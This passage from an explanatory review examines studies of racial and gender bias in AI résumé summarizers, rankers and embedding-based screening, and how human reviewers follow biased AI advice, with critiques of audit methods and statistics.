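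The evaluative sentence was more sensitive. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1 for agency, meaning how active and decisive the wording makes the applicant seem. Most reruns with the same name barely changed this score, but a few changed it a lot, and an average would have hidden those large changes. So the researchers set a threshold for each model at the 95th percentile of the differences between same-name reruns. For Gemma the threshold was 0.169, so only 5% of these reruns moved the score by more than that. If names had no effect, changing the name would also move the score past the threshold 5% of the time.

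It did so 8% to 9% of the time in Gemma's summaries, depending on the group, compared with 6% to 8% for Llama and Qwen and just over 5% for GPT-4o-mini, which is hardly more than noise. Large changes were somewhat more common for Hispanic and Asian names. A second score, for how subjective the sentence sounded, gave similar results.

These large changes did not consistently favor any group. When Gemma's sentences about Asian men and White women were compared, one group came out as more active by more than the threshold in 4.6% of all pairs, and the other did in 5.0%. Nghiem and colleagues use the term "symmetric instability" for this pattern, in which changing the name alters individual results but favors no group on average.

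It's debatable how much a recruiter would notice. In one of the starkest examples, Llama summarized an applicant for a chief executive's job. Under an Asian woman's name, the last sentence included "the ability to direct staff", and the agency score was 0.08. Under a Black man's name, it included "staff management", and the score was 0.90. The second phrase presents management as something the applicant has done, which may matter to a careful reader. But many people would miss the difference, even though the score moved across almost its entire range.

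Most of the summaries that changed a lot with a new name also changed a lot when the model was simply rerun. Among the sets of eight in which some change of name exceeded the threshold, between 72% and 88% also contained a rerun that exceeded it, depending on the model and the score. Across all sets, about 20% did. Names therefore seem to affect mainly summaries that could already come out in either of two ways.

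Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers could find fragile summaries without knowing anyone's race by running each résumé through the AI twice and sending the unstable ones to a person. This would probably catch fewer cases than their figures imply, because they counted a set as unstable if a rerun under any of its eight names changed the sentence a lot. An employer has only the applicant's real name, so it can make only one of those eight checks.

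The design also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from race or sex. Every résumé was tested with only one name from each group, so the researchers never replaced one White man's name with another's. If the model's output is unstable, any change to the input might alter it. The researchers found that large changes were usually less common between a man's and a woman's name of the same race than between names that differed in both race and sex, and that differences in name length had no effect. This suggests that what the names signal has some effect, but using a second name from the same group would have tested this more directly.

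### From wording to decisions

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the differences in wording could change who gets an interview. They had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on the original résumé, the full summary or only the summary's evaluative sentence. The main test used Gemma's summaries, whose evaluative sentences had varied most with the name, and 5,000 sets of eight.

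The flip rate is the share of matched comparisons in which changing the name changes the decision. Eight names form 28 pairs. If k of the eight versions reach the cutoff for an interview and 8 − k do not, then k(8 − k) pairs consist of one success and one failure, and the flip rate for that set is

k(8 − k) / 28.

Suppose six of the eight versions pass. Each of the six differs from each of the two that fail, so the flip rate is 6 × 2 / 28 = 12/28, or about 43%. It is zero if all eight pass or all eight fail, and reaches its maximum of 57% when they divide four to four. The researchers averaged this figure over all the sets. With a cutoff of 6 points, they got these results:

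| Judge | What the judge saw | Flip rate | Sets with scores at least 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence only | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 4.4% | 8.3% |

A flip rate of 4.4% means the decision changed in about one in 23 pairs. If every unstable set had split six to two, about one set in ten would have been unstable.

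Flips rose mainly when the judges were given only the evaluative sentence. With the full summary, GPT-4o-mini's decisions were a little more stable than with the résumé, and Gemma's were a little less stable. The cutoff could explain part of this, because full summaries received higher scores than résumés, and scores far above a cutoff rarely fall below it. But full summaries also did about as well as résumés in the last column of the table, which does not depend on a cutoff. Adding the three factual sentences to the evaluative one seems to make the judges' decisions more stable.

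The evaluative sentence evidently had some influence on the score even when the facts appeared beside it. The researchers picked out the tenth of the sets in which that sentence varied most in agency. When GPT-4o-mini judged the full summaries, its scores differed by at least two points within 15.2% of these sets, compared with 7.2% when it judged the résumés.

When the judges read the résumés directly, some groups did very slightly better than others. GPT-4o-mini gave applicants with Black or Hispanic women's names an average of 5.66 points and those with White men's names 5.50, the opposite of what the experiments with human employers found for race. With full summaries the difference disappeared, and all eight groups averaged between 6.95 and 6.97. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed that individual decisions still changed with the name.

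Nghiem and colleagues conclude that evaluative summaries turn a bias against particular groups into symmetric instability. This seems too strong, because the bias was tiny to begin with, decisions based on the résumés were already unstable, and only the evaluative sentence on its own made the instability clearly worse.

The flip rates also have no baseline for random variation. The researchers compared differences in wording with reruns, but they calculated the flip rates directly from the scores. Some of the flips would therefore have occurred even if all eight versions had carried the same name. Perhaps most would have, given how often the large changes in wording occurred in summaries that were unstable anyway. An auditor could check by generating eight summaries under a single name, having the judge score them and applying the same formula. If that gave a flip rate of 3.5%, for example,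 the names would have added only 0.9 points to the 4.4%.

The judges in this test were models, and no HR professional checked their scores. A recruiter might skip the last sentence of a summary or read only that sentence, and experiments with human reviewers are needed to find out which. All four summarizers date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the products employers use now, but auditors can repeat the method on any of those products.

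Symmetric instability can harm individual applicants even though no group loses out. If an applicant's summary falls short under her own name but would have passed under another, she has lost an interview for no good reason. It is less clear whether bias-audit laws cover such cases, since most of them compare groups.

### Counting tests instead of applicants

An earlier study, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared average summaries and found some differences by race. The researchers generated 525 résumés for 22 occupations and gave each one a Black woman's, White woman's, Black man's or White man's name. They also used 1,175 résumés from a public collection. Six models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, summarized each résumé and its suitability for the job. The researchers varied the summaries' length, randomness and use of first or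 third person, and generated every summary five times.

They measured how easy each text was to read, how long it took to read, how positive and how subjective it was, and how favorably it portrayed the person. For each of these five properties, they used a paired t-test, a standard test of whether the average difference between matched texts is larger than chance would produce. They called a significant result an "invariance violation", because changing the name should not change the summary. Their main measure is the share of tests that found a violation.

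When names were changed between men's and women's, the share was zero or close to it in every model. When they were changed between Black and White names, every model except Cohere's Command-R had some violations. Mistral's Mixtral had the highest average, at 16.8%. The share reached about 20% in the worst case, where the résumés also listed awards, clubs and volunteering that a model had written to suit the applicant's race, so these résumés differed in more than the name.

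The 20% figure is a share of tests, not the share of applicants whose summaries got worse. Seshadri and colleagues confuse the two when they write of 20% of the remaining candidates "being depicted in less preferable ways". For each model, the comparison by race involved 80 tests (five properties, two sexes and eight combinations of settings), so Mixtral's 16.8% corresponds to about 13 tests.

The share of significant tests can be much higher or lower than the share of affected applicants. Suppose that every summary for a Black-named applicant takes half a second longer to read and is otherwise equivalent. One property in five shows a significant difference, so the share is 20%, although the name has affected every applicant and probably harmed none. Now suppose that changing the name makes half of the summaries much more positive and the other half much more negative, which is called symmetric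 instability. Tests of averages cannot detect this because the average difference is zero, so the share is 0%, although the name has affected every applicant and could have harmed half of them.

A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. The study by Nghiem and colleagues included hundreds of thousands of summaries, and even differences in length of a fraction of a word were statistically significant.

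Seshadri and colleagues checked whether their five measures respond to differences recruiters care about. They asked six HR professionals in the US, Canada and the UK to choose between two summaries of the same candidate, 200 pairs in all. The summaries differed in whether they gave figures for the candidate's achievements, whether they covered only work experience or the whole résumé, and whether they stressed the individual's contribution or the team's. Most had preferences, though not always the same ones. Four of the six preferred summaries with figures, for example, and one preferred summaries without them. All five measures detected all three kinds of difference.

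This supports the choice of measures, since they at least change when a text changes in ways readers notice. But the pairs were deliberately made to differ in style, and names didn't cause the differences. The check therefore doesn't show that an HR professional would notice the differences that names did cause, or would prefer the White-named applicant's summary. To test that, the researchers would have had to show the professionals pairs of summaries written under different names, with the names removed.

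In the same study, changes of name disturbed AI rankings far more often than summaries.

### Hiding the name from the summarizer

Developers often judge summaries by how closely they match a reference text, but this can miss differences that affect a decision. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) constructed an example in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*. They generated 250 résumés for a social worker's job in New York and made four versions of each, with a White, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. Five small models summarized them, and the researchers scored each summary with ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference. Each model's scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta's Llama 2 had the highest score overall, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have chosen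 it and reported that it treated the groups equally.

The researchers then had a larger model act as the hiring manager. It rated each summary from 1 to 10 and granted an interview if the rating was 9 or 10. When Llama 2 wrote the summaries, White-named applicants got interviews about five percentage points more often than Black- or Hispanic-named applicants with the same résumés.

Two summaries by Qwen 2, another of the models, show what ROUGE can miss. When the applicant was named John Harris, the summary called him "dedicated and compassionate" and said he had "excellent interpersonal and communication skills". When he was named Diego Hernandez, it called him "dedicated", said he had "strong interpersonal skills", and was about a quarter shorter. The Hernandez summary scored higher on ROUGE, at 0.42 against 0.33, but the simulated manager interviewed only Harris. The researchers recommend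 measures that suit the job, such as the summary's length, its tone, and how often it mentions qualities that matter in a social worker, like compassion. On these measures, summaries by Google's Gemma 2 were more equal across groups than Llama 2's, and Gemma 2's gap in interviews was less than two points.

These summaries included the applicants' names, so the discrimination might have come from the simulated manager. To check, Zollo and colleagues had Llama 2 summarize the résumés without names and added the names afterward. Applicants with the same résumé now had the same summary, and the name could affect only the manager's decision. The largest gap between groups fell from 5.2 points to 2.0, so the researchers concluded that most of the discrimination came from the summarizer.

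The sample is too small to support this firmly. With 250 applicants in each group, 5.2 points are 13 interviews and 2.0 points are five. At an interview rate of about 37%, the margin of error for a gap between two independent groups of this size is about 8.5 points either way. Matching the résumés should reduce it, but the summarizer's and manager's responses were generated partly at random, which adds noise. The gap is also the largest among four groups, and the largest of several differences tends to look impressive even when all of them are due to chance. The researchers present the experiment as an illustration, and its lasting value is the method of keeping the summary fixed, changing only the name the decision-maker sees, and comparing the result with the original gap.

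An auditor should run such a test on the exact version of the model that an employer uses. The version of Gemma 2 that did well here has two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, a version with nine billion was the most sensitive to names of the four models, and in Rickman's study of care records, the model that played down women's needs was an earlier Gemma. The studies differ in too many ways to show which version is fairest, but a good result for one version does not guarantee a good result for another.

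When a vendor removes the name before the AI reads the résumé, the name cannot affect the summary, but the rest of the résumé may still reveal the applicant's group. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the activities a model wrote for the fictitious Latoya Williams included mentoring at Black Girls Code, while Heather Williams volunteered for Girls Who Code. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which examines bias from subtle cultural cues in anonymized résumés, tests for this problem by giving the model the résumé without the name and asking it to guess the applicant's group. If the model can, an audit that changes only names will miss part of what the summarizer responds to.

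## What an applicant's name changes in an AI ranking or score

Auditors can tell more easily whether a new name changed a ranker's output than a summarizer's, because a ranker produces a number or a decision. But published audits disagree about which groups rankers favor, and three studies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached three different answers. The results depend partly on how the researchers had the model choose.

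### From a small difference to a lost interview

One way to select applicants is to compare texts. An embedding model, a type of language model used for search, turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software makes one list for the job posting and one for each résumé. If d is the posting's list and r a résumé's, their cosine similarity is

sim(r, d) = (r · d) / (|r| × |d|).

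The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. The software sorts the résumés by similarity and passes on, say, the top five or the top 10%. The name is part of the résumé's text, so changing the name shifts the numbers slightly.

A general-purpose language model can instead judge each applicant separately, with a yes-or-no answer or a score. Or it can read two or more applications together and pick the best.

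With any of these methods, a tiny difference in score can decide who makes a shortlist. Suppose an employer interviews the five highest-scoring applicants for a nursing assistant job, and the fifth and sixth score 83.5 and 83.4. If a different name lowers the fifth applicant's score by 0.2 points, the sixth applicant gets the interview instead. The same reduction would not change the outcome for the first applicant, who scored 91, or the hundredth, who scored 60.

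In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, gave each a randomly chosen name and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. Résumés with Black men's names scored 0.303 points lower on average than similar résumés with White men's names. Because the model usually gave scores in multiples of five, this small average gap could mean that six résumés in 100 lost five points and the rest kept their score.

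If the employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass, and the pass rate for Black men would be 1.4 percentage points lower than for White men. One would expect that difference if just under a quarter of those five-point drops were from 80 to 75. The effect of an average score gap on interviews depends on how many applicants score close to the cutoff.

### Fourteen models answer yes or no

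The study by Gao and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the audits of human employers. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, sampled so that the companies resembled those in Kline and colleagues' experiment, and wrote four matched pairs of applicant profiles for each posting, or 24,024 pairs in all. Fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026, acted as the hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

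GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from before 2024, returned "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, seven favored Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favored Black names by about 0.4 points, but these results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no significant gap.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

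The pairs in which only one applicant got a yes show how much lies behind these averages. The counts for the last two models follow from their published gaps and totals:

| Model | Only the White-named applicant passed | Only the Black-named applicant passed | Gap (plus favors White names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
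| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 points |

Llama's answer changed with the name in 15% of pairs, but about 80% of those changes canceled out because they went in opposite directions, leaving an average gap of about 3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues did not test how often the answer changes when one White name replaces another, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with race.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. There is good evidence that newer models rarely favor White names in this task, but the evidence for a reversal depends on a single older model. The later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also all smaller or cheaper, and every model gave a one-word answer to the same question about a short, structured profile. Other researchers who gave GPT-3.5 a different task got different results.

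### One model, three answers

An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women by 0.45 points on average. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found that it favored both women and racial minorities. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and recorded interview answers. For each of 801 applicants, they made eight versions that differed in the race and sex suggested by the name, pronouns and title. Eight models then summarized each candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

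| Study of GPT-3.5 | What the model read | What it produced | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Structured profile | Yes or no | Favored men | Favored White names |
| An and colleagues | Fictitious résumé | Score from 0 to 100 | Favored women | Black women highest, Black men lowest |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real résumé and interview transcript | Summary, then ratings from 1 to 5 | Favored women | Favored Black, Hispanic and Asian names |

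The model's generation cannot explain these differences, but its version might, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 and the studies may not have used the same one. Even audits of the same version can conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits that used the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

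Gaebler and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt, another possible cause, made little difference in their setting. They reworded the instructions four times, removed the request for a summary, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and gave it only the résumé. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still rated women and minorities slightly higher.

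The wording of the job advertisement may matter more than the applicant's name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which postings in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated that emphasis when it evaluated candidates.

Another reason for the disagreement is that an average for race can hide opposite effects on men and women. In An and colleagues' results, Black women scored 0.16 points higher than White women, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower than White men. Averaged across men and women, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants. Gao and colleagues' main results for race combine men and women, so they could hide a similar pattern.

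*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), written by the researchers who ran the GPT-3.5 study, reports their later tests of four models from 2024. All five models, including GPT-3.5, scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men, so at least some newer models still put Black men at a disadvantage.

### Choosing between two applicants

A model that appears almost neutral when it scores applicants one at a time can be clearly biased when it has to choose between them. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 30,690 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. When the models scored the same CVs one at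 a time from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model had a significant gap.

A likely explanation is that similar CVs often get the same score on a ten-point scale, which hides a slight preference. When the model has to pick one CV, the name may determine which one it picks. If an employer acted on these choices, the impact ratio for men would be 43.1/56.9, or 0.76. The same model might show almost no gap in a product that scores applicants separately.

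The order of the CVs had about twice as much influence as the names. The models chose whichever CV came first 63.5% of the time. An auditor who always listed the man first would have found a strong bias toward men, so audits of this kind must alternate the order.

How researchers signal group membership also affects the result. When Rozado added a line to each CV stating the applicant's sex, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested 20 models on decisions such as promotions, university admissions and loans. The models chose women 56.4% of the time when the documents stated each person's sex and 54.1% when only the names indicated it. Stating ethnicity produced an extremely small difference, and names alone produced none. The preference for women largely disappeared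 when the models were choosing whom to lay off, evict or blame.

The résumés in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status instead of using names. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations. The candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, so the researchers used a regression to separate the influence of each characteristic.

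Among the 20 models trained to follow instructions, the odds of choosing a woman over an equally qualified man were 1.13 to 1, or 53 choices in 100. Black candidates were chosen in about 52 of 100 comparisons with equally qualified White candidates, and disabled candidates in about 48 of 100 comparisons with candidates without a disability.

Developers train a language model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and observe social norms, a stage called alignment. Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs of models from before and after this stage. Alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. One possible reason for the penalty is that the safety examples used to train one of the models, Olmo 3, rarely included arguments for the equal standing of disabled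 people.

The study's title makes alignment sound worse than the results justify. Before alignment, the models chose almost at random, and little in the résumés affected their choices. Alignment increased the absolute effects of demographic traits on applicants, but it also made the influence of qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank.

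These results only partly support Gao and colleagues' explanation for the reversal they found. Gao and colleagues suggest that early models learned a preference for White names from their training text and that later alignment reversed it. But the unaligned models in Wang and colleagues' study already slightly favored Black candidates, and GPT-3.5-turbo was itself an aligned model.

Task format is the best-supported reason audits disagree, because Rozado varied it while keeping the models and CVs the same. Most comparisons between model generations or résumé sources involve studies that differ in several ways at once.

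### When any new name reshuffles the ranking

In an older study of embedding models, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) compared 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions. They put different names on the résumés, took the 10% most similar to each description and tested whether Black and White names were equally common among them. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names were significantly more common in 85.1% of the tests, and White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27.

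The 85.1% is a share of tests, not of applicants, and it depended on which names the researchers used. In the main experiment, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, which roughly matches the ratio of the two populations in the US. When the researchers used White names about as rare as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) repeated the 85.1% but left out the reversal in their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

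The models may thus have favored names because they were familiar, not because they were White. The frequency counts are rough, because they presumably include uses of May, Hope and Virginia as a month, an ordinary word and a state. The first result would matter even if familiarity was the cause, because White applicants in the US tend to have more common names. A ranker that favored common names would therefore put Black applicants at a disadvantage even if it didn't respond to race.

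Seshadri and colleagues tested how stable such rankings are. They had four embedding models rank résumés for real job postings, changed the race or sex that the name suggested, and measured what share of the top five résumés dropped out. On average, 45.75% did. Even with a shortlist of 100, more than 12% dropped out for every model.

The researchers then replaced names with similarly common names from the same group, and résumés dropped out at about the same rate. Replacing line breaks with spaces, which doesn't change a word of the résumé, also caused 72.76% of the top five to drop out of the ranking by Mistral's model.

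Rankings by similarity are probably so fragile because the scores are close together. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, résumés from the right occupation were on average only 0.04 more similar to a job description than résumés from other occupations. Résumés within one occupation presumably differ even less, so a small change in score can move an applicant many places. Selection also exaggerates the drop-out rate. A résumé reaches the top five partly because its exact wording happens to suit the model, so almost any change is more likely to lower its rank than to raise it.

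Not all of the 46% should therefore be called discrimination. If an applicant loses her place because her name is Ebony rather than Kenya, the result is arbitrary but not due to her race. Rerunning the same résumé would not reveal this, because an embedding model gives practically the same output every time, so there would seem to be no noise. The auditor needs a second name from the same group as a baseline.

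Similar drop-out rates do not rule out discrimination either, because averaging the two directions of a name swap can hide it. With Mistral's model, 63.28% of top-five applicants dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, but only 27.93% did when a woman's name became a man's. The average is about 46%, almost the same as the overall rate, although this model clearly favored men. The other three models leaned toward women. An auditor should therefore report each direction separately and compare both with swaps within the same group.

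The baseline matters for scores as well. In *FAIRE* (2025), an audit of five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on average scored the original résumés higher than versions altered to signal any race, including White. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored résumés lower when they included a name, while others scored them higher. An auditor who compared a Black-named résumé only with the unaltered original could conclude that a model scores Black applicants lower because of their race, when it scores any altered résumé lower.

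### Résumés written by AI

An AI ranking can also depend on whether an applicant used AI to write the application. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was in wide use and had several models write new versions. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers accounted for differences in quality.

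In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs themselves. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced this preference by 17% to 63%.

An applicant's choice of AI can matter even when every applicant uses one. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 500 job candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. The evaluators gave lower scores to letters by two small models that people can run free on a laptop. The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CV, with the most favored model's average advantage falling from 0.45 points to 0.12.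 But in the worst combination of writing models and evaluator, about two of 25 strong candidates still lost their places because of the model that wrote their letter.

If one group of applicants uses AI less often or relies more on free models, a ranker with these preferences will select fewer of them. A matched-pair audit that changes only names would miss this because both applications contain the same text. Neither study compared demographic groups, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

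### Whether the scores reflect qualifications

A ranker can pass a matched-pair audit because it ignores qualifications. A ranker that picked applicants at random would favor no group, and the unaligned models in Wang and colleagues' study came close to picking at random. Their small demographic gaps would have looked good in an audit, but the models would have been useless to an employer.

Aligned models do respond to qualifications. In Wang and colleagues' study, they were more likely to choose candidates with more education, experience and skills, and an extra year of education influenced their choices about as much as being a woman did. In the cover-letter study by Pagan and colleagues, evaluators that saw only the CV scored well-matched candidates 2.25 points higher on average than moderately matched ones. They also ranked candidates in nearly the same order, with an average correlation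 above 0.9 between evaluators.

Pagan and colleagues decided which candidates were well matched by measuring the similarity between each CV and the job description, so their results mainly show that language models agree with another automated measure. Testing whether the scores predict job performance would require performance records for people who were hired, ideally including some whom the ranker had scored low.

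An auditor without such records can still test the ranker on résumés of clearly different quality. If it gives a trained nursing assistant and an applicant with no relevant experience about the same score, treating names equally is not a reason to use it.

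## How reviewers respond to biased AI advice in experiments

A biased ranking harms an applicant only if the reviewer acts on it. Researchers test how often this happens by giving people a hiring task, controlling how biased the AI's advice is, and recording whom they choose. The results vary widely, from participants in one experiment who copied nearly all of the AI's bias to professionals in another who mostly ignored the advice and followed their own preferences.

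### Copying, correcting, overcorrecting and adding bias

Suppose a recruiter chooses between a White and a Black applicant who are equally qualified for each of 100 nursing assistant jobs. When the AI recommends both groups equally often, she picks the White applicant 50 times. Then the AI recommends the White applicant 70 times. If she copies the bias, she also picks the White applicant 70 times. If she corrects part of it, she might do so 60 times, and if she overcorrects, 45 times. If she instead adds her own bias to the AI's, she might pick the White applicant 55 times with the neutral AI and 75 times with the biased one.

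Pass-through is the share of a bias in the AI output that reappears in the reviewer's decisions. It equals the shift in human choices from the neutral condition, divided by the shift in the AI's recommendations:

pass-through = (H_biased − H_neutral) / (A_biased − A_neutral).

H is the share of human choices that favor a group, and A is the share of AI recommendations that favor it. Copying the AI gives 20/20, or 1. The partial correction gives 10/20, or 0.5, and the overcorrection gives −5/20, or −0.25. A result above 1 would mean that the recruiter exaggerated the AI's bias.

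The recruiter who adds her own bias also has a pass-through of 1, because her choices shift from 55 to 75. Pass-through therefore measures only how much she follows the AI. Her own bias shows up in the neutral condition, so an experiment needs both her pass-through and her result in that condition.

### When people copied the AI

For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and had usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth had experience in a different occupation and served as an attention check.

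GPT-4o wrote the work histories. For each job, the researchers used the four histories that another group of participants had rated most alike in quality. They signaled race through names and memberships in organizations such as a Black student association, so the signal was stronger than in an audit that changes only names. All the candidates were men. Eight of the 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner, were high-status and paid $110,000 or more. The other eight, such as home health aide, were low-status and paid about $30,000 to $35,000.

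The researchers simulated the AI's advice so they could set its bias exactly. Participants first chose candidates without advice, then completed three more rounds in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The neutral AI recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three embedding models preferred White candidates, measured using Wilson and Caliskan's method, and reversed those rates for other participants.

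The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 rounds (15%) because participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the neutral and moderate advice that the first participants saw. In each of the remaining 1,526 rounds, the participant had picked three of the four qualified candidates, two from one group and one from the other. The researchers estimated how often the two were White.

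Without advice, participants favored the White candidates 49% of the time for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status ones. Neutral advice did not change this significantly. Biased advice changed it a great deal:

| Job status | AI's advice | AI favored White candidates | People favored White candidates | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | |
| High | Moderate bias toward White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 1.11 |
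| High | Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 0.83 |
| High | Moderate bias toward the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 1.01 |
| High | Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0.79 |
| Low | Neutral | 50.0% | 53.7% | |
| Low | Moderate bias toward White candidates | 76.5% | 70.4% | 0.63 |
| Low | Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 84.8% | 0.62 |
| Low | Moderate bias toward the other group | 23.5% | 22.7% | 1.17 |
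| Low | Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 13.8% | 0.80 |

The last column is calculated from the study's published figures, averaging the AI's rates over the Black, Asian and Hispanic comparisons. Pass-through ranges from about 0.6 to 1.2. When the AI was severely biased in high-status jobs, people favored the same group as the AI about 90% of the time, whichever group that was.

The values above 1 are not good evidence that people exaggerated the AI's bias. With moderately biased advice, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. The two most different values for moderate bias in low-status jobs, 0.63 and 1.17, also depend heavily on the neutral condition, in which participants happened to favor White candidates slightly. An auditor can avoid relying on the neutral condition by comparing opposite biases directly. For moderate bias in low-status jobs,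 people's choices differed by 47.7 points and the AI's recommendations by 53.0, so pass-through was 0.90. The same calculation gives 1.06 for moderate bias in high-status jobs, and 0.81 and 0.71 for severe bias in high- and low-status jobs. People copied most of the bias in every case, but a somewhat smaller share when the AI recommended only one group.

Each choice had to include at least one candidate from each group, so the 90% figure does not mean that White candidates got 90% of the interviews. If White candidates take two of the three places in 90.4% of choices, about 95% of them get an interview, compared with 55% of the other group. The impact ratio is 0.58, which is still a large disadvantage for candidates with equally good résumés.

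Some of this copying may have been reasonable from the participants' point of view. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and each participant had to reject one. Someone with no other reason to prefer a candidate might as well use the AI's advice to break the tie. Reviewers may follow biased advice less often when one applicant is clearly better than another. But many real decisions also involve similar applicants, and as with rankings, a small bias matters most in those cases.

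The near-equal choices without advice don't show that people have stopped discriminating. Each participant made only one such choice, so there were at most 528 choices, and the margin of error was at least plus or minus four percentage points. The study could easily have missed a gap of about 2 points, like the one Kline and colleagues found among large employers. The participants also knew they were in a study, though the researchers did not tell them it was about race until the end.

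Asking people whether they rely on the AI is a poor way to measure its influence. When the severely biased AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its advice as poor were 44.6 points less likely to favor White candidates than when they had no advice. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only about 4 points when it matched the stereotype that links White people with high-status jobs and other groups with low-status ones, but by 49 points when it contradicted that stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognize stereotypical bias more easily. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

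### Whether a test of unconscious bias helps

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterward. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. Someone who sorts faster when high-status words share a key with White faces than with Black faces is thought to associate White people with high status. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

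Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. In high-status jobs, for example, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0%. The effect of task order differed significantly between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the pairwise comparisons behind the 13% was significant.

The researchers conclude that the test can make people more resilient to biased AI, which goes further than their results. The effect of task order differed between the two kinds of job, but they did not show that it changed how closely people followed the AI. The test might have made people choose fewer stereotypical candidates overall while still following the AI just as closely. Participants' test scores also did not help predict their choices. An employer should therefore not rely on the test to protect applicants from a biased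 ranker.

### When professionals mostly ignored the AI

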